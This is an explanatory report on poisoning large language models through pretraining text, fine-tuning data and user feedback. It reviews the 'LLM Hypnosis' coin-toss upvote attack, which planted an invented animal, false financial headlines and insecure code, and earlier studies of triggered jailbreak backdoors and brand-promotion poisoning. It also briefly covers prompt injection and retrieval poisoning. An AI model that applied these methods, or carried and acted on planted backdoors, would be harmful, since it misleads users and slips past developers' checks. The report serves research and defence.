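# Data poisoning of large language models through training text, fine-tuning data and user feedback

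## How language models learn, and where outsiders can reach the data

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns nearly everything it can do from text that other people wrote or rated, and no developer can read more than a small fraction of that text before training starts. Someone who gets a few words or ratings into the training data may therefore be able to change the model's behavior without breaking into the developer's systems. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces data poisoning in deep neural networks to a 2017 image-recognition experiment, in which researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures and so taught a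 network to misread stop signs that carried them.

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, each example in the data changes the weights slightly. Developers train models in stages, and different people supply the data for each stage.

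### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, puts the text in that model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens.

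OpenAI lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as one source, along with other public datasets and pages its own crawler collected between about 2018 and December 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources: Common Crawl, a company crawler, and specialised datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and more than 100,000 public datasets.

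An outsider can put up a web page, write on a forum or upload a dataset, and wait for a developer to collect it. An outsider can also take over pages that a dataset already includes. Publishers sometimes distribute a web-scale dataset as a list of addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Text that is online may still not reach a model, because developers filter their data. OpenAI reports filtering for quality and safety and removing duplicates, and Anthropic reports deduplication and classification for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These filters may still miss deliberate poison, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding it in a large corpus may be very difficult.

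### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text. Ask it a question and it may well produce more questions. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant: the developer collects example prompts, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. These datasets are tiny next to a pretraining corpus. For an experiment on poisoning several stages in a row, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. (Commercial sets are presumably a good deal larger.)

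The examples come from hired annotators, other models, and third parties whose data, as Sanderson and colleagues note, a developer cannot always verify. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for many tasks, and that experienced professionals produced samples of real office work. It also trains on synthetic examples from its own and other companies' models. Publishing a web page gives an outsider less influence over this data. A contractor could poison it by deliberately writing bad answers, or someone could upload an attractive instruction dataset and wait for a developer to download it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention that attackers might infiltrate contractors, but note that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web.

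### Preference tuning

Preference tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers that people liked and less likely to produce answers they disliked. The data consists of either pairs of answers, with one marked as better, or single answers rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Pairs suit paid annotators, who have time to compare, while the buttons under a chatbot's answer yield single ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often rely on both annotators and ordinary users, and periodically update their models with the feedback.

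An outsider could therefore work as an annotator and label pairs falsely, publish a corrupted preference dataset, or rate responses dishonestly in the chatbot. It is less clear how much companies use these ratings in training. Anthropic states that when a user sends feedback, such as by clicking a thumbs button, it may train on the chat, and it lists preference data among the training text for Claude Opus 5. It does not say that it uses the thumbs rating itself as a preference label. OpenAI says that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, but does not mention ratings.

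### How a rating becomes a changed model

The oldest method uses a second model, called a reward model. The developer trains it on pairs of answers until it scores the answer people preferred higher than the one they rejected. The language model then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model makes the language model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well.

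A false vote can affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, so it must first change the reward model despite any honest votes on similar answers. If it succeeds, the change also affects the scores of answers that no person ever rated.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model. For each pair of answers, training adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it is in the frozen copy. The adjustment is large while the model barely separates the two answers and shrinks as the gap widens. An attacker with access to the records only has to swap a pair's labels to train the model towards the worse answer.

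Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, does not need pairs of answers to compare. A thumbs-up raises the probability of the rated answer, and a thumbs-down lowers it. KTO also uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference, and it allows for how far the model's answers in general have already moved away from that copy. The method suits product feedback because chatbot users usually see one answer and click one button.

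An upvote doesn't record why the user liked an answer. Hillel and colleagues point out that preference tuning reinforces every token in a liked answer, so an upvote given for a clear layout also makes the model more likely to repeat the answer's claims. An upvote from someone who wants to spread those claims has the same effect.

### Backdoors, and attacks that need no trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, phrase or context. Souly and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor, including one that makes a model produce gibberish and one that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Standard tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and testers do not know what the trigger is.

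Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed edits, such as an inserted word, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the text, such as its sentence structure. When the trigger is a rare string, the attacker will nearly always be the one who sets off the backdoor. But a trigger can also be a name or topic that people type anyway, in which case ordinary users will set off the backdoor unknowingly.

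Other attacks need no trigger. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger", after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged, because the model misbehaves even though the user's question is unaltered. Hillel and colleagues used this kind of attack when they planted false claims through upvotes and downvotes. Such an attack changes the model for everyone, though usually on only one subject. Anyone who asks about the invented animal gets the invented facts, while the model's other answers may be as good as before. The attacker risks discovery, since any tester who happens to ask the right question will see the falsehood. A backdoor stays hidden but has no effect until somebody supplies the trigger.

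### What poisoning is not

Some attacks look like poisoning from the outside but don't change the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text that a developer meant as data can act as a command. Prompt injection exploits this. A user may type an overriding instruction directly, or a third party may hide one in an email or web page that the model later processes for someone else.

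A related attack is to plant pages for a chatbot to find. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first run a search, place the documents they find next to the user's question, and answer from those documents. Someone who gets a false page into the search results can make the chatbot repeat the falsehood without any change to its training. The literature sometimes calls this poisoning the knowledge base, which makes it easy to confuse with poisoning the training data.

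In both cases, the planted text affects the model's answers only while it is in the model's context, so new conversations are unaffected once the page is removed. By contrast, poisoned training data changes the weights, so the behaviour persists across conversations and can pass into products that other companies build on the same model. Deleting the source page afterwards does not fix the model, which needs further training or a return to older weights. A single page can have both effects if a search tool retrieves it this week and a crawler collects it for next year's model. An observer who sees a chatbot repeat a planted claim cannot tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the model's context or its training.

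In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure or the weights and gives the victim the finished model. This requires no access to the victim's data, and results from these attacks provide little evidence of what corrupted data can do.

### Two kinds of attacker

Experiments differ greatly in what they let the attacker do. A privileged attacker can write or relabel training records directly. Souly and colleagues assume someone who can modify a fixed number of examples in any way. Sanderson and colleagues let the attacker replace a set fraction of each dataset, choosing both the prompt and the label. A privileged attacker can be an outsider. Hillel and colleagues count the poisoning of pretraining data as privileged too, and a person whose web page ends up in the corpus has written that training text word for word. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers also assume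 the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use.

An attacker who is an ordinary user can only send prompts and rate the model's answers, as in the formal definition by Hillel and colleagues. The model writes every answer, so the attacker cannot upvote a falsehood until the model has written it. This position is much weaker than a privileged attacker's, so success rates from experiments with privileged attackers do not carry over to it.

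### Measuring success and counting poison

Studies usually give their main result as an attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Each study defines its own test of success. For one backdoor, Souly and colleagues counted how often the model switched from English to German after the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves and counted those that complied with a harmful request. Hillel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for some results and a second language model as judge for others. A rate of 90% on one of these tests is therefore not equivalent to 90% on another. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the wider field are "routinely incomparable" because it lacks reliable benchmarks.

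A success rate also means little without a figure for clean inputs. A model that answered everything in German would score perfectly on the language-switching test, but that would be an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore report clean accuracy, the share of outputs in which the model keeps to its language when the trigger is absent. They also test phrases that resemble the trigger to see how precise the backdoor is. When an attack has no trigger, researchers can test the model's general knowledge before and after the poisoning, as Hillel and colleagues did.

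The poison count is the number of poisoned documents, examples or votes in a training stage, and the poison share is the percentage of that stage's data that is poisoned. For example, Souly and colleagues poisoned their pretraining runs with 250 documents averaging about 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 tokens in total. Their largest model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, so its poison share was about 0.00016%, or roughly one token in 620,000.

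For the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the data, more than twenty times their share of a 260-billion-token corpus. Earlier pretraining work assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. In the larger corpus, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and the number grows with the corpus. Larger training sets therefore give some protection against attacks that need a fixed share of the data, but not against attacks that need a fixed number of documents.

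Published poisoning rates can also mislead when they are calculated from only part of the dataset. Sanderson and colleagues report a poison ratio of 2% for supervised fine-tuning, but that ratio covers only the 4,500 refusal examples. The 90 poisoned examples make up about 0.37% of all 24,500 examples.

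## The 2025 experiment that changed a model with upvotes and downvotes

In July 2025 Hilel and colleagues published the first version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which tested how far an ordinary user can change a language model with only prompts and ratings. They used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion weights. They mixed ordinary feedback with feedback from a simulated attacker, trained the model on the mixture, and tested it on the attacker's subject. The attacker promoted claims about an animal that does not exist in one experiment, false financial news in another, and computer code with a security hole in a third.

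The attack had a large effect in all three cases when tested with multiple-choice questions. Hilel and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, apparently in a workshop. For that version they also asked the model open questions, and its answers mostly did not include the invented facts or the false news.

### Making the model write the falsehood

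An ordinary user can upvote a falsehood only after the model has written it. A model will almost never make up a particular stock market crash without being prompted, so a user who waits for that specific falsehood may never get the chance to upvote it.

Hilel and colleagues get around this by putting the falsehood into the prompt. The attacker writes one true statement and one false one, and instructs the model to toss a coin and reply with the statement the coin selects. The attacker upvotes the reply if it is the false statement and can downvote it if it is the true one. The developer receives a prompt, an answer the model produced and a vote, just as it would from an honest user.

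Preference tuning changes the probability of the answer given the prompt. Although the attacker's prompt contains the false sentence word for word, the sentence has no effect on the model until the model repeats it in an answer and somebody rates that answer.

Once the developer trains the model on these votes, the false statement becomes more likely after the coin-toss prompt. This helps the attacker only if the change carries over to plain questions from other people, and it might not, because the model might just learn to favour heads.

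Hilel and colleagues give three conditions for a good attack prompt. It should resemble the target question, whose answer the attacker wants to change, because a change in the weights is more likely to carry over between similar prompts. It should make the false answer reasonably likely, or the attacker will have nothing to upvote. It should not make the false answer certain, because upvoting an answer the model would have given anyway changes it very little. On their poster, they combine the last two conditions into one rule, which is to pick a prompt after which the true and false answers are equally likely.

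They tried two kinds of prompt. The first, Flip, contains only the coin-toss instruction and the two statements. The second, Flip + Q, adds the target question at the end to make the prompt more like what a later user will type.

Language models can roughly imitate a coin flip when choosing between two statements. In the 2026 version, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, over five trials of 30 samples. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, gave it 46.67% of the time, over three trials of 300. Zephyr was the least even, giving it 68% of the time, and it sometimes added other text around the statement. The GPT-5 figure covers only this first step, in which the attacker gets the model to produce the falsehood. Hilel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on any votes.

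### The KTO loss

To turn votes into changed weights, Hilel and colleagues mainly used KTO, the method for single ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define it by the following quantity, the loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

where

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has an upvote}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a downvote}\end{cases}$$

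$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the rated answer, $D$ is the collection of ratings, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in the frozen copy.
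- $r_\theta$ is the implied reward. It is zero when both models find the answer equally likely, positive when training has made the answer more likely and negative when training has made it less likely.
- $z_0$ is the reference point. It measures how far the trained model's answers in general, written $y'$, have moved from those of the frozen copy. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)
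- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is steepest at $t=0$.
- $\beta$ sets how soon the curve flattens out. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default.
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on upvotes and downvotes, both 1 by default, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The $\lambda_y$ in the loss only keeps the total from going below zero.

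Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling a great many answers from the model, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Training then treats $z_0$ as a fixed number.

The loss falls when the reward of an upvoted answer rises above $z_0$ and when the reward of a downvoted answer falls below it. The formula does not take into account whether the answer is true. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every reward and $z_0$ are zero. Every vote is then at the steepest part of the loss curve, so a false upvote initially has the same influence as an honest one.

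In KTO, an answer's contribution to training approaches zero as its reward becomes very high or very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this can help when the data contains wrong labels, because KTO ignores an upvoted answer that has become very unlikely under the model. This could in principle weaken a poisoning attack, but only if honest votes had already made the falsehood unlikely. There are no such votes on an invented animal that nobody else has asked about. The same effect does limit the attacker, because further upvotes achieve little once the falsehood has become much more likely than it was in the frozen copy.

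### Why an even split works best

Hilel and colleagues argue for the even split in general terms. A short calculation made for this report quantifies their argument.

Suppose the attack prompt has only two possible answers, the false one with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$. Let $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the false answer, which the attacker wants to raise. As $s$ increases, $\log p$ changes at the rate $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-p$. At the start of training, when all rewards are zero, the KTO loss multiplies every vote by the same constant, $c=\lambda\beta/4$, because the slope of $\sigma$ at zero is 1/4 and upvotes and downvotes have equal weight by default.

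An upvote on the false answer then pushes $s$ up by $c(1-p)$, and a downvote on the true answer pushes it up by $cp$. The first happens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the expected push per prompt is

$$p\cdot c(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot cp = 2c\,p(1-p).$$

An attacker who upvotes falsehoods but never downvotes produces half that push. In both cases, the push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$.

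| Probability of the false answer | $p(1-p)$ | Push per prompt, compared with an even split | Prompts needed for 200 upvoted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 19% | 4,000 |
| 0.43 (GPT-5) | 0.2451 | 98% | about 465 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 100% | 400 |
| 0.68 (Zephyr) | 0.2176 | 87% | about 294 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19% | about 211 |

A prompt with $p=0.5$ is thus worth about 5.3 prompts with $p=0.05$. Each upvote on a rare false answer pushes harder (0.95 against 0.5), but the attacker can cast only a tenth as many. A slightly unfair coin makes little difference, since the effect at Zephyr's 68% is only 13% below the maximum.

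The comparison is per prompt, so it measures how much work the attacker does. If you compare by poisoned vote in the finished dataset instead, an upvote on a rare answer has the stronger effect.

The same expression appears in work on reinforcement learning in which the model's answers are simply right or wrong. *LearnAlign* (2025) derives that the size of the update from a prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a steeper relation for one such training algorithm, with the change in probability proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. This would make the change about twelve times as large at a 50% success rate as at 5%. Neither paper deals with user votes, but with either kind of training, a model learns little from a prompt to which it nearly always responds in the same way.

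The calculation describes the first step of training, on the attack prompt. Only an experiment can measure how much of the effect carries over to the target question.

### Invented facts

The invented animal is called a Wag and lives in African jungles. Hilel and colleagues had a language model make up further details about it, and collected ordinary model answers to the question "What is a Wag?" One of the true alternatives they print describes a dog-walking app. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) came from the attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

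The test left out the coin-toss instruction. It gave the model a question about the Wag and two statements, one false and one not, and measured how often the model assigned the false statement the higher probability. The rate was 5% before the attack, 51% after training on the Flip votes, and 65% after Flip + Q. For comparison, a model trained on records from a privileged attacker reached 97%.

The difference between 65% and 97% is roughly how much effectiveness an attacker loses by having only an ordinary user's access. The 14-point gap between the two user-only variants supports the condition that an attack prompt should resemble the target question. Hilel and colleagues suggest that repeatedly pairing the question with the false answer creates an association that persists without the coin-toss instruction.

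The result of 51% is evidence of an attack because the starting point was 5%. The model had firmly preferred the true statement, and the votes removed that preference, leaving its choices close to chance. The first version of the paper gives the starting point as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another. The 2026 version gives 5%, which is also more plausible, since observing a rate of 0.05% would take at least 2,000 questions.

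The appendix also leaves unclear whether the test sentences were separate from the training sentences. It describes a split between training and test data, but the printed configuration specifies ten invented facts and assigns a single file of them to both. If the same sentences did appear in both, the test partly measures whether the model recognises sentences it has seen with an upvote. That would still be an unwelcome change in the model, but a smaller one than if the model treated the Wag as a real animal in new contexts.

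The model may also have learned to favour heads, or more exactly whichever option comes first. In all the printed attack prompts, the false statement is assigned to heads and comes before the true one, and in the printed test questions the false statement is again the first option. Swapping the order in half of the questions would help distinguish a preference for the falsehood from a preference for the first option.

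The model's general ability hardly changed. Hilel and colleagues found that its scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, stayed around 60%. A developer who checked only such benchmarks before release would not have noticed the poisoning.

### False financial news

A model has no prior knowledge of an invented animal that could conflict with the poisoned feedback. The second experiment used false but plausible headlines about real institutions, which the model already knew a lot about. The headlines reported events such as a crash in a major American share index or an emergency decision by the Federal Reserve. Hilel and colleagues tested how the effect depends on the amount of poisoned and ordinary feedback by varying the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and ordinary examples from 0 to 10,000, with 240 runs per setting.

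With 2,000 ordinary examples in the training data, adding poisoned votes raised the rate at which the model preferred the false headline from 26.75% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate rose from 32% to 73%. The effect was reported as statistically significant with 100 or more poisoned examples.

They conclude from this that success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned votes. They suggest that the attacker's votes all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other matters and push in directions that neither help nor hinder the attack. Their data supports a slightly weaker claim. Five times as much ordinary feedback shrank the gain from about 58 percentage points to 41, so dilution did weaken the attack, but far less than one would expect if only the share of poisoned votes mattered.

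It is unclear how few poisoned votes are enough when there are 10,000 ordinary ones. The 2026 version describes the 73% as representing a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean 100 poisoned votes. But the experiment used up to 1,000, a ratio of 1 to 10. The difference matters for estimating how much effort an attack takes.

The ordinary feedback also included no downvotes from users who asked about the stock market and saw the false headline. Such votes would directly counteract the attacker's. A live product would probably collect some, because share prices are a popular subject, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would take to cancel 200 hostile votes.

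Even before the attack, the model preferred a false headline in 27% to 34% of cases, so it was already unreliable on this subject. Hilel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is vague. They argue that it makes their results conservative, since the attack's effect had to be detectable against a noisy background. One could also argue the reverse, that a model with weak preferences on a subject is easier to change.

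In the 2026 version, the rate is 80.7% for a training set of 2,000 examples with 10% poisoned. Hilel and colleagues report 86.7% for Flip + Q on the poster. The TinyMMLU score rose by about 2% in this experiment, presumably due to noise.

### Insecure code

In the third experiment, the attacker upvoted programs that contact a website without checking its security certificate. The certificate assures a program that it is talking to the real site. Without the check, someone who controls the network between them can read or alter the traffic. Working programmers often skip this check, usually to silence an error message, so the model's training data contains many examples of it, unlike the crash headline.

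In the first version of the paper, the rate at which the model preferred the insecure program rose from 0–3% to 53% after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, which makes 2,000 hostile votes. Hilel and colleagues also write that a few hundred votes are enough for such an attack, but this run can't support that claim. In the 2026 version, the same 53% appears with a training set of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, or 200 votes. The two descriptions can't both be of the same run. If the later one is right, the claim about a few hundred votes holds.

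It is also not entirely clear how many options the test had. The main text describes a choice between two programs, while the appendix describes three: the insecure program, a generic one and a secure one. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time with two options and 33% with three.

The code experiment is the most worrying of the three because the effect showed up when the model wrote freely. In the 2026 version, Hilel and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and then gave it open programming tasks. The model left out the certificate check in 60% of its programs, while its TinyMMLU score stayed at about 70%. The researchers could count these programs by searching for the insecure setting, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

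### Preferring a falsehood and volunteering one

For facts and news, the results were very different with open questions, where the model saw only a question, such as what a Wag is, and wrote its own answer. Hilel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. The false claims did not take hold in any of these combinations, and the model answered as it would have without the poisoning. The largest and most heavily poisoned set contained 2,000 hostile votes, ten times as many as had moved the forced choice from 5% to 65%.

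The model gave poisoned answers only when the researchers increased the number of examples to 10,000, half of them poisoned with Flip + Q. It then did so in 16% of cases. The researchers call this run preliminary. The poster by Hilel and colleagues lists 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, both "at large training data volume". An ordinary user could not plausibly supply half of a developer's feedback unless the developer collects very little.

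GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave each answer one score for repeating the planted claims and another for subtler traces, such as an unexplained negative tone. The first score made up 70% of the total and the second 30%, and answers with a total of at least 0.4 out of 1 counted as poisoned. Subtler traces alone could contribute at most 0.3, so a poisoned answer had to repeat at least part of a planted claim.

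The two results are compatible because the forced choice compares only two sentences out of everything the model might write. Suppose, for illustration, that after a plain question the model would write the true sentence once in 100,000 attempts and the false one once in a million. If training makes the false sentence twenty times as likely, it becomes more likely than the true one, which counts as a success on the test. But the model would still almost never write either sentence, because it has thousands of other ways to answer.

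*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a separate experiment, in which a privileged attacker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO run. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer to a question about AI took a negative view of the technology, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negative view. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, assigned a higher probability to the negative answer in 6.5% of these pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new questions about AI, 30% of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen's were negative, up from 1% for each model.

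Part of this gap exists because the near-perfect scores are for pairs the models had trained on, while the lower scores are for different questions. Another part may come from DPO, because a model can satisfy its objective by making the rejected answer less likely without becoming likely to give the preferred one. The success rate in a two-way comparison is therefore a poor guide to what the model will write for users.

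Hilel and colleagues think the code attack survived the move to open questions because it is easier to shift a model towards a behaviour it already has than to introduce a new concept against its existing knowledge. The prompts may also have played a part. The printed attack prompt for code begins with the same request that a later user would make and adds the coin toss afterwards, so it meets the similarity condition fairly well. An insecure program also differs from a secure one in a single setting, so the model can write many different programs and still do what the attacker wants, whereas there are a limited number of ways to claim that an index crashed.

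### The same attack with DPO

The first version of the study used only KTO, so the weakness might have been specific to that loss. For the 2026 version, Hilel and colleagues repeated the test of invented facts with DPO, using 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned pairs. The false option scored higher "in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean a rate of 11% or a rise of 11 percentage points. False answers appeared in 5% of open-ended responses.

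Hilel and colleagues state in their abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, so the vulnerability is not specific to one loss. That seems fair, but the paper also calls the effects of the two methods comparable, which doesn't seem right. Even on the generous reading, the 11 points with DPO are a small fraction of the rise of 46 or 60 points with KTO. The gap might be due to DPO itself or to the training settings, because Hilel and colleagues changed only the loss, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that good settings for DPO do not necessarily carry over to KTO.

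DPO also requires more of an ordinary user, because it needs pairs of answers. A coin-toss prompt readily produces both answers, but they become a pair only if the chatbot shows them side by side or the developer later combines separate ratings.

### How far this is from a live product

A script, rather than real users, produced the feedback in this study. It matched prompts with true or false answers from a prepared collection and assigned the votes by rule. This shortcut is reasonable because the coin-toss measurements show that a real user could have obtained such answers, but it leaves out some complications. For instance, Zephyr did not always reply with only the statement, and an upvote on a reply with extra text would reinforce that text too.

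Hilel and colleagues' claim that "a single user" can change a model describes the access that the attack requires. They did not test the attack on a deployed chatbot. One person could plausibly do the work, since an attacker who votes on both outcomes could produce 200 votes from 200 prompts, which would take less than three and a half hours at one prompt a minute. Whether those votes would end up in a training run depends on how providers use ratings.

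Whether the attack would work on a commercial system also depends on how the provider filters feedback. Two hundred coin-toss prompts on one subject from one account would look suspicious to anyone who checked, and a provider could cap the number of votes per account or discard ratings on prompts that dictate the answer. Hilel and colleagues say that commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers cannot evaluate, and that they contacted major providers about the attack. The filters those providers apply to feedback are not publicly known.

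The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, may matter as much as the number of votes. Hilel and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001, twenty times the 0.000005 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO, with or without LoRA. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that performance is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. At the higher rate, each vote moves the model considerably further. A developer who uses a lower rate might see a smaller effect from the same 200 votes, or need more passes over the data to get the same effect.

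The trained models were also small. All the results in the first version come from one model with 7 billion weights, and the step with GPT-5 didn't involve training. A larger model's knowledge might be harder to change, or the model might follow the coin-toss instruction more exactly and learn the association faster. I can't tell which from the published numbers.

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* includes a related DPO experiment, but its attacker wrote the training pairs directly, so it doesn't test the central claim that votes on the model's own answers are enough to change it. The evidence for that claim still comes from one team.

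## Other experiments with corrupted preferences and feedback

Researchers had been corrupting preference data for well over a year before Hillel and colleagues tried it with votes alone. In most of these experiments, the attacker could write or relabel pairs of answers. Other studies have looked at attackers who can only submit prompts, and at models that learn bad behaviour from users' ratings without an attack.

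### An annotator with a secret word

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a paid annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each one, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. This attacker wants the trained model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

To simulate this, they edited HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used only the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, and in some of these they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model followed by PPO.

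The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After training on data that included 212 poisoned pairs (0.5% of the total), the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5% of pairs with the trigger and about 74% without it.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor emerged only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, which is about 2,100 pairs, and this was true for both model sizes. Rando and Tramèr got it to work at 3% by running PPO over the data twice, or by poisoning only prompts about murder. The murder backdoor worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to other kinds of harm.

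Models trained on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone did not learn a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, so the reward model and PPO seem to have made the backdoor general. RLHF makes the attack harder, but an attacker who succeeds gets a more useful backdoor.

In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also from 2023, Wang, Wu and colleagues used false rankings to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The poisoned model's answer was longer than a clean model's on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% without it. The second figure is close to the 50% expected if neither model tended to write longer answers.

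### Promoting a company or a cause

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that needed no trigger. They tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group in its answers and describe it positively or negatively. The six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used another language model to rewrite good answers to include the mention, then added these to the preference data as preferred answers. They also added pairs that trained the reward model to score mentions with the wrong sentiment lower.

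They poisoned two datasets by adding 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 3,500 pairs (1%) to Stanford Human Preferences, whose 349,000 pairs come from up- and downvotes on Reddit. They inserted the pairs directly and did not try to produce them by voting on Reddit.

Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, and trained it with best-of-N instead of PPO. The language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model was then trained on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They repeated this three times.

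There were 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two sentiments and two datasets, and 18 of them succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the share of answers mentioning the target with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive attacks, at least 95% of the answers praised the target, even when the question had nothing to do with it, so these attacks would soon be detected.

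The 1% figure understates the share of poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. That stage used only the best answer to each prompt, so the 2,000 new answers made up 5.1% of its training data for the Reddit dataset.

### Choosing which labels to flip

By 2024 many developers had replaced PPO with DPO, which is simpler and more stable. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO with the same harmlessness pairs and the same kind of backdoor that Rando and Tramèr had used. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion weights.

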